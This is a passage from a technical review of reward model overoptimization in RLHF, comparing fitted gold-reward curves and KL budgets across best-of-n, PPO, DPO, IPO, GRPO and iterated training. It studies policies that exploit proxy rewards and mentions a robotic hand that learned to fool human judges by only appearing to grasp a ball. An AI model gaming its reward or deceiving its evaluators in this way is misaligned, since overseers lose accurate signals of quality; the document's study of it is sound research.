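Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, conclude instead that effective KL budgets are "inherently model-dependent". They trained Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Some runs used the usual KL penalty. Others used an entropy bonus, which gives extra reward for responses to which the policy assigns low probability. Unlike the KL penalty, this bonus doesn't depend on the starting model.

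With the bonus and a low learning rate, the KL of the 1-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter policies grew steadily without an immediate collapse. At all six bonus strengths, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at similar KLs and never beat its starting point. With a KL penalty, the same policy trained well even at a learning rate ten times higher.

The two sets of experiments differ in almost everything except the question:

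| | Gao and colleagues | Çağatan and Akgün |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 1.2B and 6B | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Reward model | The same for both policies | Starts from a fine-tuned policy, so it probably changes with policy size |
| Algorithm | Best-of-n and PPO | RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method without PPO's value network |
| Extra term in the reward | None | KL penalty or entropy bonus |
| Task | General instructions | Summaries of at most 53 tokens |
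| Measure of quality | 6B gold reward model | GPT-4o-mini's preferences |
| What they compared | KL at the gold peak | Whether runs collapsed at similar KLs |

The reward model is probably the most important difference. If it changes along with the policy, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the safe KL should change too. The entropy bonus also changes what a nat of KL means, because it rewards the policy for becoming more random, which increases KL without improving the summaries, and nothing pulls the policy back as it drifts.

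These results show no trend with size, since the middle-sized policy was the one that failed. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with one random seed and say that they can't fully separate the pattern from chance variation between runs. Their results are a reason not to copy a KL budget from one combination of policy, reward model and objective to another, but they don't refute the narrower finding that changing policy size alone didn't move the peak.

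### Judges and policies that grow separately

In ordinary DPO the policy defines its own reward, so the model-size results of Rafailov and colleagues can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov varied the two separately in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write which is better. They train the policy with online DPO, in which it keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the reward model's choices between them.

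The gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It is right 79% of the time, and it labels the data for two kinds of smaller judges. Answer-only judges learn to state a verdict directly, while thinking judges learn through reinforcement learning to reason first. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family.

The researchers paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion. The two sets share one pair, so there are eight distinct pairs, and using two kinds of judge gives 16 configurations. During training they saved stories every ten steps and gave each checkpoint an Elo rating based on the gold evaluator's preferences. A 400-point lead in Elo means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

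They summarize each run by the average rating of its five best checkpoints and fit that number with six coefficients: an intercept, a slope for the logarithm of policy size, a slope for the logarithm of judge size, and a correction to each of these for thinking judges. The fit explains 95% of the variance, with a typical error of 51 Elo points. It gives these gains:

| Kind of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
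|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 Elo (wins 73% of comparisons) | 136 Elo (69%) |
| Thinking | 119 Elo (66%) | 116 Elo (66%) |

Larger judges kept improving results even when they were bigger than the policy, which fits Gao and colleagues' trend with reward-model size. But the 8-billion-parameter thinking judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

Raychev and colleagues call their fit a descriptive summary of a sparse grid, not a prediction of the effect of another doubling. The gold evaluator that rated the checkpoints also selected the best ones, and there was only one training run per configuration. The 95% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every coefficient has its own correction for thinking judges. The fit therefore amounts to two separate ones, each with three coefficients and eight points. Every configuration has a 4-billion-parameter policy, a 4-billion-parameter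 judge or both, so the data can't show whether the two gains add up when both models grow.

These coefficients also differ from α and β because they describe how good the best checkpoints were and don't involve KL. In the six highest-rated configurations, the best checkpoint came at step 420 or later, out of about 460. Some of those runs might have kept improving, so their "peaks" may only mark the end of the recorded training. Weakening the DPO penalty also raised the highest gold rating, from 357 at λ = 0.1 to 1,122 at λ = 0.002, the weakest penalty tested, which also suggests that many runs stopped before overoptimization began.

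Overoptimization was clearest with thinking judges, and there policy size did seem to matter. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. In a related comparison, the 4-billion policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

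This looks like the early exploitation that Gao and colleagues expected and didn't find, but it is hard to compare with their result because it is measured in steps rather than KL. If the 8-billion-parameter policy moved through KL more than twice as fast as the 4-billion one, both could have peaked at the same KL. Gao and colleagues found that the larger policy covered less KL per step, and if that happened here too, the larger policy peaked at a lower KL. The saved KL data can't show which happened, because earlier analysis code had smoothed some of the values and a few are negative. Raychev and colleagues decline to derive a safe threshold from them.

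### Held-out accuracy as a guide to robustness

The same experiments suggest that developers can't judge a reward model's robustness from its held-out performance. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only judges did. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher gold peak in seven of the eight pairs of sizes, and their peaks were 126 Elo points higher on average across all eight. A thinking judge could also produce a worse policy after further training had made it more accurate. One judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% of the time after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

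Gao and colleagues' hypothesis was about the loss of reward models trained in a single way, so it could still hold within a family of otherwise identical models. It evidently doesn't extend to accuracy across different training methods. One likely reason is that developers measure held-out accuracy on stories written by people, whereas during optimization the reward model has to compare stories from a policy that keeps changing.

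The gold evaluator may have favoured the answer-only judges, because it is an answer-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both sides, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no better than chance. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

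## Does a curve fitted for one algorithm hold for another?

The curve's rise-and-fall shape carries over between algorithms, but its fitted values mostly don't. A KL budget that suits best-of-n is far too small for PPO, and the experiments with DPO don't establish where its peak lies relative to PPO's.

The claim that a fitted curve carries over could mean that the same formula fits both algorithms, that the same α and β fit both, or that gold reward peaks at the same KL. To reuse a KL budget, a developer only needs the peak KL to be the same. A shared formula doesn't guarantee that, because the peak depends on α/β. Under the PPO formula, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats if α/β is 2 and at 403 nats if α/β is 4.

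| Change | Same formula? | Same coefficients? | Same peak KL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a KL penalty to PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing best-of-n with PPO | No | No | No, PPO peaks at a higher KL |
| Replacing PPO with DPO, IPO or SLiC | Fits, but so does a quadratic in d | Not compared | Not compared |
| Training IPO on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset | Similar shape | No | Unclear |
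| Retraining the reward model between rounds | Not tested | No | Unclear |

### Best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues attribute PPO's much greater use of KL than best-of-n to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with log n, whereas each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step.

Splitting the KL into two parts makes the difference clearer. For a given prompt, let s be a response's proxy score. The chain rule for KL gives

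$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},s})}_{\text{change in the scores}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]}_{\text{change among responses with equal scores}}$$

For best-of-n the second part is zero, because the method selects by score alone and doesn't change the proportions among equally scored responses. PPO can change those proportions. If the reference policy answers a question in ten equally common styles that score equally well, and PPO trains the policy to use only one of them, KL increases by log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the proxy reward stays the same.

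The two algorithms look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, but they still differ. Early on, PPO needs a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward. The plot doesn't show why. PPO may change which responses it produces at a given proxy score, and those can be better or worse than the reference policy's responses with that score.

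A curve of gold reward against proxy reward doesn't always hold across runs either. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Runs with and without a penalty therefore share a curve of gold reward against KL, but not one against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

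### Best-of-n as a cheap pilot for PPO

Best-of-n is a convenient pilot because it needs no training and one large pool of responses gives the whole curve. It can help a developer choose between reward models, since under both algorithms β falls as the reward model grows.

A curve fitted for one algorithm can't supply the KL budget for another. In the invented examples used earlier, true reward peaks at 4 nats for best-of-n and at 55 for PPO. A PPO run that stopped at 4 nats would get only 62% of its available gain. Using PPO's budget for best-of-n isn't possible in practice, because reaching 55 nats would take about 10²⁴ samples per prompt.

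A developer could instead carry over the proxy score, by finding the average proxy score at which best-of-n's gold reward peaks and stopping PPO when its responses to the same prompts reach that average. PPO's gold reward peaks higher than best-of-n's, so if it is still below best-of-n's at that score, PPO's peak must come later. The rule would then stop PPO too early, which is usually safer than stopping too late. Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as a possible measure of optimization but don't test it as a stopping rule.

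The rule has some weaknesses. A KL penalty would raise the proxy score without raising gold reward, so the run might stop well before its peak. PPO also depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. With a large, robust reward model, best-of-n may not peak at any practical n, so there would be no score to carry over.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC

Direct alignment algorithms are a harder case because they have no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested three of them, which differ only in the loss they apply to each preference pair. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. All three losses depend on the same quantity:

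$$z = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

| Algorithm | Loss | What happens as z grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Reaches zero at z = 1 and stays there |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Reaches zero at z = 1, then rises again |

With λ = 0.1, z = 1 means the log ratio is 10 nats higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Of the three methods, only IPO penalizes a pair for exceeding that gap.

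Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each model size with each of three losses at seven penalty strengths, for a total of 63 one-epoch runs. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Performance rose and then fell with all three losses. Under the same penalties, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and began to overoptimize almost at once. IPO kept the KL lower than DPO and SLiC did, as the shape of its loss suggests, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends in a smaller set of runs with Google's Gemma 2 2B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

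Many of the weakly penalized runs peaked in the first quarter of the epoch. That quarter is only about 180 steps at 128 pairs per step, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues saved only a few checkpoints per run, so they could locate these peaks only roughly.

### What the fits to direct alignment runs support

The PPO formula fits these win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fits them about as well, so we can't tell from these fits whether DPO follows the PPO law.

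Rafailov and colleagues also evaluated the fits on the same points they used to choose the coefficients, so the fits don't test prediction. When they use only the end of each run, a curve has seven points, one per penalty strength. This curve shows what happens as the penalty weakens, which may not match what happens as a single run continues.

The points are noisy too. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so near 50% its standard error is about 3 percentage points. Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once because of the cost, so their results don't show how much the peak would vary between repeated runs.

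Win rate can also peak later than average reward. Suppose training raises the reward of 95% of a policy's responses by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the reward of the other 5% by 10. Average reward falls by about 0.2 standard deviations. If reward was normally distributed before training, the new policy still wins about 55% of comparisons with the old one, because a response loses only one comparison however bad it is. α and β from a win-rate curve are therefore not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' values, and the peak KL may also differ.

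A developer can't rely on the proxy-reward axis either. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, within each model size, between how accurately DPO's implicit reward classified preference pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries. Training loss was no better at predicting summary quality.

Correcting a known flaw can also change the curve. DPO tends to make responses longer, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction. The corrected model's win rate still rose and then fell, but at low KL it was lower than the uncorrected model's, so a curve fitted without the correction would have been wrong for it.

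### How DPO can drift without a reward model to exploit

PPO overoptimizes by trying new responses on the reward model and reinforcing those that score too highly. DPO never does this, yet it also overoptimizes. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which only compares responses in the dataset and leaves the probability of all other responses largely undetermined.

Their simplest example has one prompt, three possible responses and a dataset of two comparisons. The labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ in one comparison and y₂ to y₁ in the other. Any policy that keeps the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ minimizes the total DPO loss. If that ratio is 1, a policy that splits its answers evenly between y₁ and y₂ is optimal, and so is one that always answers y₃, which appears in neither comparison.

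A made-up example shows how far the policy can move. Suppose the reference policy writes y₃ once in 10,000 answers and divides the rest evenly between y₁ and y₂. Another policy writes y₃ 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1%. It has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, but its KL from the reference is 9.2 nats. PPO with a KL penalty would subtract 9.2λ from this policy's average reward, because it measures the penalty on responses that the policy itself writes.

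Training can shift probability to y₃ even without conflicting labels. Suppose the dataset contains only the comparison in which y₁ beats y₂. Training can then cut the probability of y₁ by a factor of 10 and that of y₂ by a factor of 1,000. With λ = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the preferred response has become less likely and the policy now writes y₃ about 95% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a toy experiment. They trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step, first on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, the network moved a substantial share of its probability to paths that weren't in the preference data. The DPO results varied considerably from run to run.

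If the DPO loss doesn't determine which responses gain probability, two runs with the same data and penalty could reach the same KL with different policies and different gold rewards. That would make gold reward harder to predict from KL. Real language models are more constrained than a toy network, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Repeated runs would show how much gold reward varies at the same KL.

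### Training on fresh responses

Labelling responses from the current policy removes some of this freedom, because a response that becomes common will soon appear in a comparison. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline version trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The online version samples new pairs from the policy as it changes, and a preference model trained on the same dataset picks the winner of each pair.

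Online training was compared with offline training on four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. A larger gold preference model judged each policy's responses against those of a fixed baseline policy. With both versions, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest advantage in summarization and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain this advantage, because the online runs used one fixed group of settings while the offline results combined many.

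The two versions have the same loss, reference policy and human comparisons, yet their curves differ. A fitted curve therefore depends on the source of the training responses as well as the loss, so the label on an "IPO" or "DPO" curve needs to include the version.

The advantage of online training is hard to explain because it uses no additional human judgements. Tang and colleagues found that neither the narrower range of responses in the fixed dataset nor their lower quality convincingly explained it. Offline training improved when the dataset came from a policy close to the starting one. They also found that offline training made policies better at classifying pairs but worse at writing responses, which is consistent with implicit-reward accuracy being a poor guide to response quality.

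Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute overoptimization in these algorithms to the KL penalty. Near the start of training, the direct alignment loss contains a term that grows with the square of the gap between the two log ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, following the gradient of that term also reduces the KL. With a fixed dataset, this is true only while the policy remains close to the reference policy, so the penalty stops working properly once the policy has moved far enough to need correcting.

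Their remedy is to weight each pair in the dataset by how likely its two responses are under the current policy relative to the reference policy. This approximates training on fresh samples from the current policy, and a cap on the weights keeps a few pairs from dominating. The weights shrink as the policy moves away from the dataset's responses, so training gradually stops on its own.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts and scored its summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. With a weak penalty, ordinary DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version levelled off at a d of about 5.5 and kept its win rate. With a stronger penalty, the weighted version moved further in KL than the other methods. The KL reached at a given λ therefore depends on the algorithm, so a λ tuned for one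 is a poor guide for another.

A d of 5.5 would mean a KL of about 30 nats, but that number may be wrong. The KL estimator in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix inverts one probability ratio. If their code does the same, it estimates the KL plus the χ² divergence, which can be far larger than the KL alone. For best-of-55, for example, that sum is about 30, while the KL is only 3 nats. The comparison between methods may still hold despite such an error, but the 30-nat figure is too unreliable to use as a KL budget.

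### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also stop, collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. In the k-round version of Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the gain. Each round contributes (d/k)β log k of that increase, because log(d/k) = log d − log k.

With the invented PPO values, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain from a single round peaks at 0.74 standard deviations. Over the same total distance, the gain rises to 1.25 with two rounds, 1.55 with three and 1.76 with four, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

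If each of the k rounds is longer and runs to its own peak, the formula predicts k times the gain of a single round. Four rounds would gain 2.96 standard deviations and end at four times the d, or a KL of about 870 nats instead of 55.

The calculation works only if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. Each round must also start from the policy that the last one produced, and the new reward model must be as accurate around that policy as the first was around the reference policy. The calculation would probably fail for a policy that has lost most of its variety, because PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples.

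*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* offers a comparison without fitting the formula. The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each of the four rounds collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds.

Retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it in any configuration. In the first round, gold scores fell sharply beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept positive scores even at high KL. The improvement flattened after about three rounds.

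The best results came from restarting at the reference policy each round and training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. Because the policy restarts, its distances from the reference don't accumulate across rounds. The gain must therefore come from a better curve as the reward model improves, which Gao and colleagues' calculation doesn't allow for because it holds α and β fixed. Part of the improvement comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model has four times as much as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did better than the first round's, so having preferences on an optimized policy's responses must help too.

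Starting each round from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, gave the worst results. In one such configuration, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward was zero or lower in the third and fourth rounds, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in its responses. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, but the most badly overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

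This isn't a fair test of the predicted gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues' argument is about splitting a given distance into shorter rounds, but these rounds ran long enough to overoptimize. The formula predicts a loss for any round that goes past its zero point, and repeating such a round would add to the loss. A better test would stop each round near its peak before collecting new preferences.

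A developer who restarts each round from the reference policy can treat the first round's KL budget as a cautious one for later rounds, because true reward declines less at high KL in those rounds. A developer who continues from the last policy has less reason to reuse the budget, and training too long in the first round may do damage that later rounds can't repair.

### GRPO and rubric rewards

Aouad and colleagues define their curve for the policy that maximizes proxy reward within a given KL budget, whichever algorithm produces it. When that policy reweights responses by the exponential of their proxy score, equally scored responses keep their relative probabilities so, as with best-of-n, none of the KL comes from changes among those responses. This curve should therefore look more like best-of-n's than PPO's, and a budget based on it would probably be too tight for a PPO run.

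GRPO, which many developers now use in place of PPO, also updates the policy's weights step by step, so it can increase KL without changing the scores. That makes a PPO curve a more plausible starting guess for GRPO than a best-of-n curve, but the coefficients still have to be fitted for GRPO. In the GRPO runs of Zhang and colleagues, true reward rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but the proxy scores had been given artificially heavy tails, so those runs don't show where true reward would peak with an ordinary reward model.

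Rubric rewards, in which a judge model scores each response against a list of criteria, replace the proxy and often the optimizer too. Gao and colleagues' trends are based on the reward model's parameter count and the number of preference pairs used to train it, and a rubric has neither. A developer would therefore have to measure gold reward again, even if the algorithm were still PPO.

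## How accurate have predictions been beyond the data they were fitted to?

The most convincing test is Gao and colleagues' advance prediction for best-of-n, which they report held. But the extrapolation was short, and they tested it on the same reward models they had used for fitting. Evidence for the more useful predictions is weaker, because most published curves describe the data they were fitted to.

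The table sorts the main results by how much the researchers already knew when they made the comparison.

| Result | Formula chosen before seeing the test data | Coefficients fitted without the test data | New reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, best-of-n from 6 to 10 nats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO from low to high KL | No | Yes | No |
| Aouad and colleagues, peak height against amount of data | Yes, from theory | No | No |
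| Rafailov and colleagues, win rates for direct alignment | Yes, from Gao and colleagues | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues, peak scores by reward-model size | No | No | No |
| Raychev and colleagues, ratings by model size | No | No | No |

None of these studies predicted where gold reward would peak for a reward model outside the fit and then measured the peak.

### Best-of-n beyond 1,000 samples

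Gao and colleagues call their best-of-n result a "true advance prediction". They chose the formula before collecting the data beyond n = 1,000, and they fitted its coefficients only to the earlier data.

The new data extend d by a factor of only 1.3, but extrapolation errors grow quickly. Suppose the measurements are evenly spaced in d and have equal, independent noise. At 1.3 times the largest fitted d, the standard error of the predicted gain is 2.4 times its value at the edge of the fitted range. At twice the largest fitted d, it is 8 times that edge value.

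The test can also distinguish between rival formulas. The invented best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at 4 nats. A curve with the PPO formula can match it at n = 10 and n = 1,000 and stay within about 0.05 standard deviations of it in between. At n = 60,000, however, that curve predicts a gain of 0.88, while the best-of-n formula predicts 0.66. With gold scores for 2,500 prompts, an experimenter could measure the gain to about 0.02 and tell which prediction was right.

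The test checks the predicted peak directly for only some reward models. In the earlier invented example, gold reward peaked at 3.2 nats for a reward model with 300 million parameters, at 6.3 for one with 3 billion and at 13.4 for one with 30 billion. A fit to data up to 6 nats would already include the smallest model's peak, so new data from 6 to 10 nats would test only the predicted fall after it. For the middle model, the new data would test the predicted peak. For the largest, they would test only how the rise slows down.

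In the real experiment, smaller reward models had a larger β, so their peaks are more likely to lie inside the fitted range. Gao and colleagues plot the comparison, but in the text they don't give error figures or say which peaks lay beyond the cut-off. The result is good evidence for the shape of the best-of-n curve, but developers can't use it to put a margin of error on a predicted peak.

### PPO from low to high KL

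Gao and colleagues also fitted the PPO formula to the low-KL part of their runs and extended it to higher KL. This is a weaker test because the high-KL data had already influenced their choice of formula. They chose it after seeing full curves and rejected other formulas partly because those extrapolated worse. A formula chosen this way will tend to do better on the runs that helped select it than on new ones.

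Under the same assumptions about noise, doubling d beyond the fitted range multiplies the standard error of the predicted gain by 4.6 for the PPO formula, compared with 8 for best-of-n. These figures apply only to the gain at a given KL. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a run could follow the predicted gain closely and still peak at a quite different KL from the one predicted. As with best-of-n, the text includes no error figures or indication of whether the peaks lay inside the fitted range.

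### A reward model outside the fit

The trend across reward-model sizes would let a developer predict a peak before collecting any gold scores. Experimenters could test such predictions with data like Gao and colleagues'. They would leave out the largest reward model, fit the trends in α and β to the others, and compare the peak they predict for the omitted model with the measured one.

Caballero and colleagues use a similar procedure for ordinary scaling curves, which relate a model's error to its size, data and training time. They hold out the points at larger scales and use some of the remaining points for validation, to choose how complicated the formula should be. They then refit the formula to all the remaining points, including the validation points, and measure its error on the held-out points.

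On one set of language-model results, the full formula had a typical held-out error of 0.8%. Three simplified versions had errors of 1.5% to 2.0%, although all four formulas can approximate the same range of curves. With published errors of this kind for gold-reward peaks, readers could judge how far to trust a prediction.

Testing a predicted peak also requires precise gold measurements, because the curve is flat at the top. Aouad and colleagues evaluate best-of-n on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. At n = 8,192, best-of-n selects one response per prompt, so the average gold score comes from only 128 responses. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.09. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the KL where gold reward peaks loses 9% of the peak gain. If the peak gain is one standard deviation, that loss is no larger than the standard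 error. Comparing different values of n on the same prompts reduces the noise, but a predicted peak KL that is wrong by a factor of two could still pass the test.

Measurements along a training run can be noisier still. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a policy's gold Elo rating rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460, while in a parallel run with a different judge, the rating fell from 577 to 501 over the same steps. Some of this may be real change in the policies, but the highest checkpoint is a poor measure of where a smooth curve peaks.

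The KL values on the horizontal axis can also be unreliable. Because of problems with their saved KL data, Raychev and colleagues no longer treat their earlier, exploratory fits against KL as quantitative evidence. Anyone who wants to check a predicted peak later needs to save the raw KL for each checkpoint.

### Replications with open models

Experiments outside OpenAI have reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward, which is easier than predicting where it peaks. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* did so with Pythia models, using both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The amount of label noise can affect where gold reward peaks, so a peak measured at one noise level may not hold at another.

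Aouad and colleagues recorded each proxy's highest average gold score on a grid of n values ending at 8,192. If gold reward is still rising at the end of the grid, this procedure records the score at n = 8,192 as the peak, although the true peak is higher and occurs at a larger n.

The pattern also appears with rubric rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical prompts and evaluated on a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened to 44 percentage points, which implies that the gold score fell to about 28%. A policy trained on science prompts had a larger drop, 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

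These peaks were observed rather than predicted, but such a run can still roughly test a formula. If d grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, then step 600 was at 2.5 times the d of the peak, where the PPO formula predicts that 79% of the gain is lost. The medical policy had lost about 3 points by then, so the formula fits only if the policy had gained about 4 points at its peak. If it had gained much more, the fall was slower than the formula predicts. A proper check would use measured KL instead of assuming how it grew.

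### Runs that never turn down

Some runs end before gold reward falls. These runs set a lower limit on the peak, but they don't show that the reward model is safe to optimize indefinitely.

If gold reward is still rising at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, α/β must be at least 5.7 under the best-of-n formula, because the peak is at d = α/(2β) and d has already reached 2.83. The data can't set an upper limit on α/β unless the curve has bent enough to estimate β. If someone records 8.0 nats as the peak anyway, a trend fitted across reward models will be too flat. This matters most for the largest reward models because they peak latest.

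In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, with a DPO penalty of λ = 0.1, the recorded peak depended on where the KL data ended. Among the checkpoints with saved KL values, the highest gold rating was 357, at step 250. The next checkpoint, at step 260, was rated about 378 but had no saved KL value, so a plot of rating against KL would omit it and show a maximum of 357.

### When the gold judge shares the proxy's errors

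A prediction can match the gold measurements and still be wrong about what people want. If the gold judge overrates the same bad responses as the proxy, its scores won't show the full fall in true reward, and the measured peak will come after the true one.

The invented curves show how large the effect can be. Suppose the gold judge measures α correctly but underestimates β. A developer then stops where the judge's scores peak.

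| Share of true β that the judge detects | Best-of-n: measured peak | True gain kept, as a share of the maximum | PPO: measured peak | True gain kept, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 nats | 100% | 55 nats | 100% |
| 90% | 4.9 nats | 99% | 106 nats | 93% |
| 80% | 6.3 nats | 94% | 245 nats | 53% |
| 50% | 16 nats | 0% | 22,000 nats | Far below zero |

A judge that misses a fifth of the downturn does little harm with best-of-n, but with PPO it would lose the developer almost half of the available gain. If the judge misses half, best-of-n stops exactly where true reward has returned to its starting value, and PPO has no useful stopping point.

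Replacing the gold model with people removes errors that only neural networks make, but people make systematic errors too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. This fooled the people who judged the videos, and a reward model trained on their judgements would learn the same mistake. Adding similar judges would reduce random disagreement but not this shared error, so even a large panel would see no decline in quality.

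Using several reward models has a similar limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because the models can share error patterns. If a policy finds a response that all the models overrate, their agreement isn't evidence that the response is good.

The problem is worse with LLM judges because developers often build the judge and the reward model from the same family of models. Raychev and colleagues did this, and their gold evaluator was an answer-only model, like one of the two kinds of judge they compared.

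Their check with a larger Qwen3 model gives a sense of how much the choice of judge can matter. They compared the best stories from policies trained with answer-only judges against the best from policies trained with thinking judges. The Elo gaps imply the win rates in the middle column:

| Size of the judge used in training | Answer-only win rate implied by gold Elo | Win rate according to the other model |
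|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 69% | 43% (17 of 40) |
| 14 billion parameters | 82% | 63% (25 of 40) |

The second model was less favourable to the answer-only side in both cases. The samples are small, the Elo gaps are uncertain and the second model had different instructions, so the table doesn't show that the gold evaluator was biased. But a drop of around 20 percentage points is large compared with the differences that determine where a flat curve peaks.

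Raychev and colleagues also suggest that the amount of shared error may change during training. A fine-tuned judge might fall back on its original model's preferences when scoring stories unlike its training data. If the gold evaluator and the answer-only judges share those preferences, they would agree more as the policy drifted, whether or not the stories were improving. Raychev and colleagues propose testing this by comparing the gold evaluator with its own model before fine-tuning, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, but they haven't done so. If the effect is real, the gold score would be least reliable at high KL, where forecasts most need checking.

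### Predicting the proxy score from a small sample

Predicting how the proxy score itself will grow under best-of-n can be much easier. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate the average highest score among N responses from a much smaller sample. They assume that the upper tail of the score distribution follows a normal distribution, whatever the shape of the rest.

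1. Draw a sample of responses to the prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Keep the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 5%, and calculate the mean m and standard deviation s of their scores.
3. Find the normal distribution whose top 5% has the same mean and standard deviation. In that range, a standard normal distribution has a mean of 2.06 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The fitted distribution therefore has σ = s/0.37 and μ = m − 2.06σ.
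4. Predict the highest of N scores as μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected highest of N standard normal draws.

For example, suppose the top 25 of 500 responses have an average score of 4.06 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The fitted distribution then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. E(10,000) is 3.85, so the predicted score for best-of-10,000 is 5.85. The estimate of σ is rough because it comes from only 25 scores. If it were 20% too high and the average of the top 25 were exact, the prediction would be too high by 0.36.

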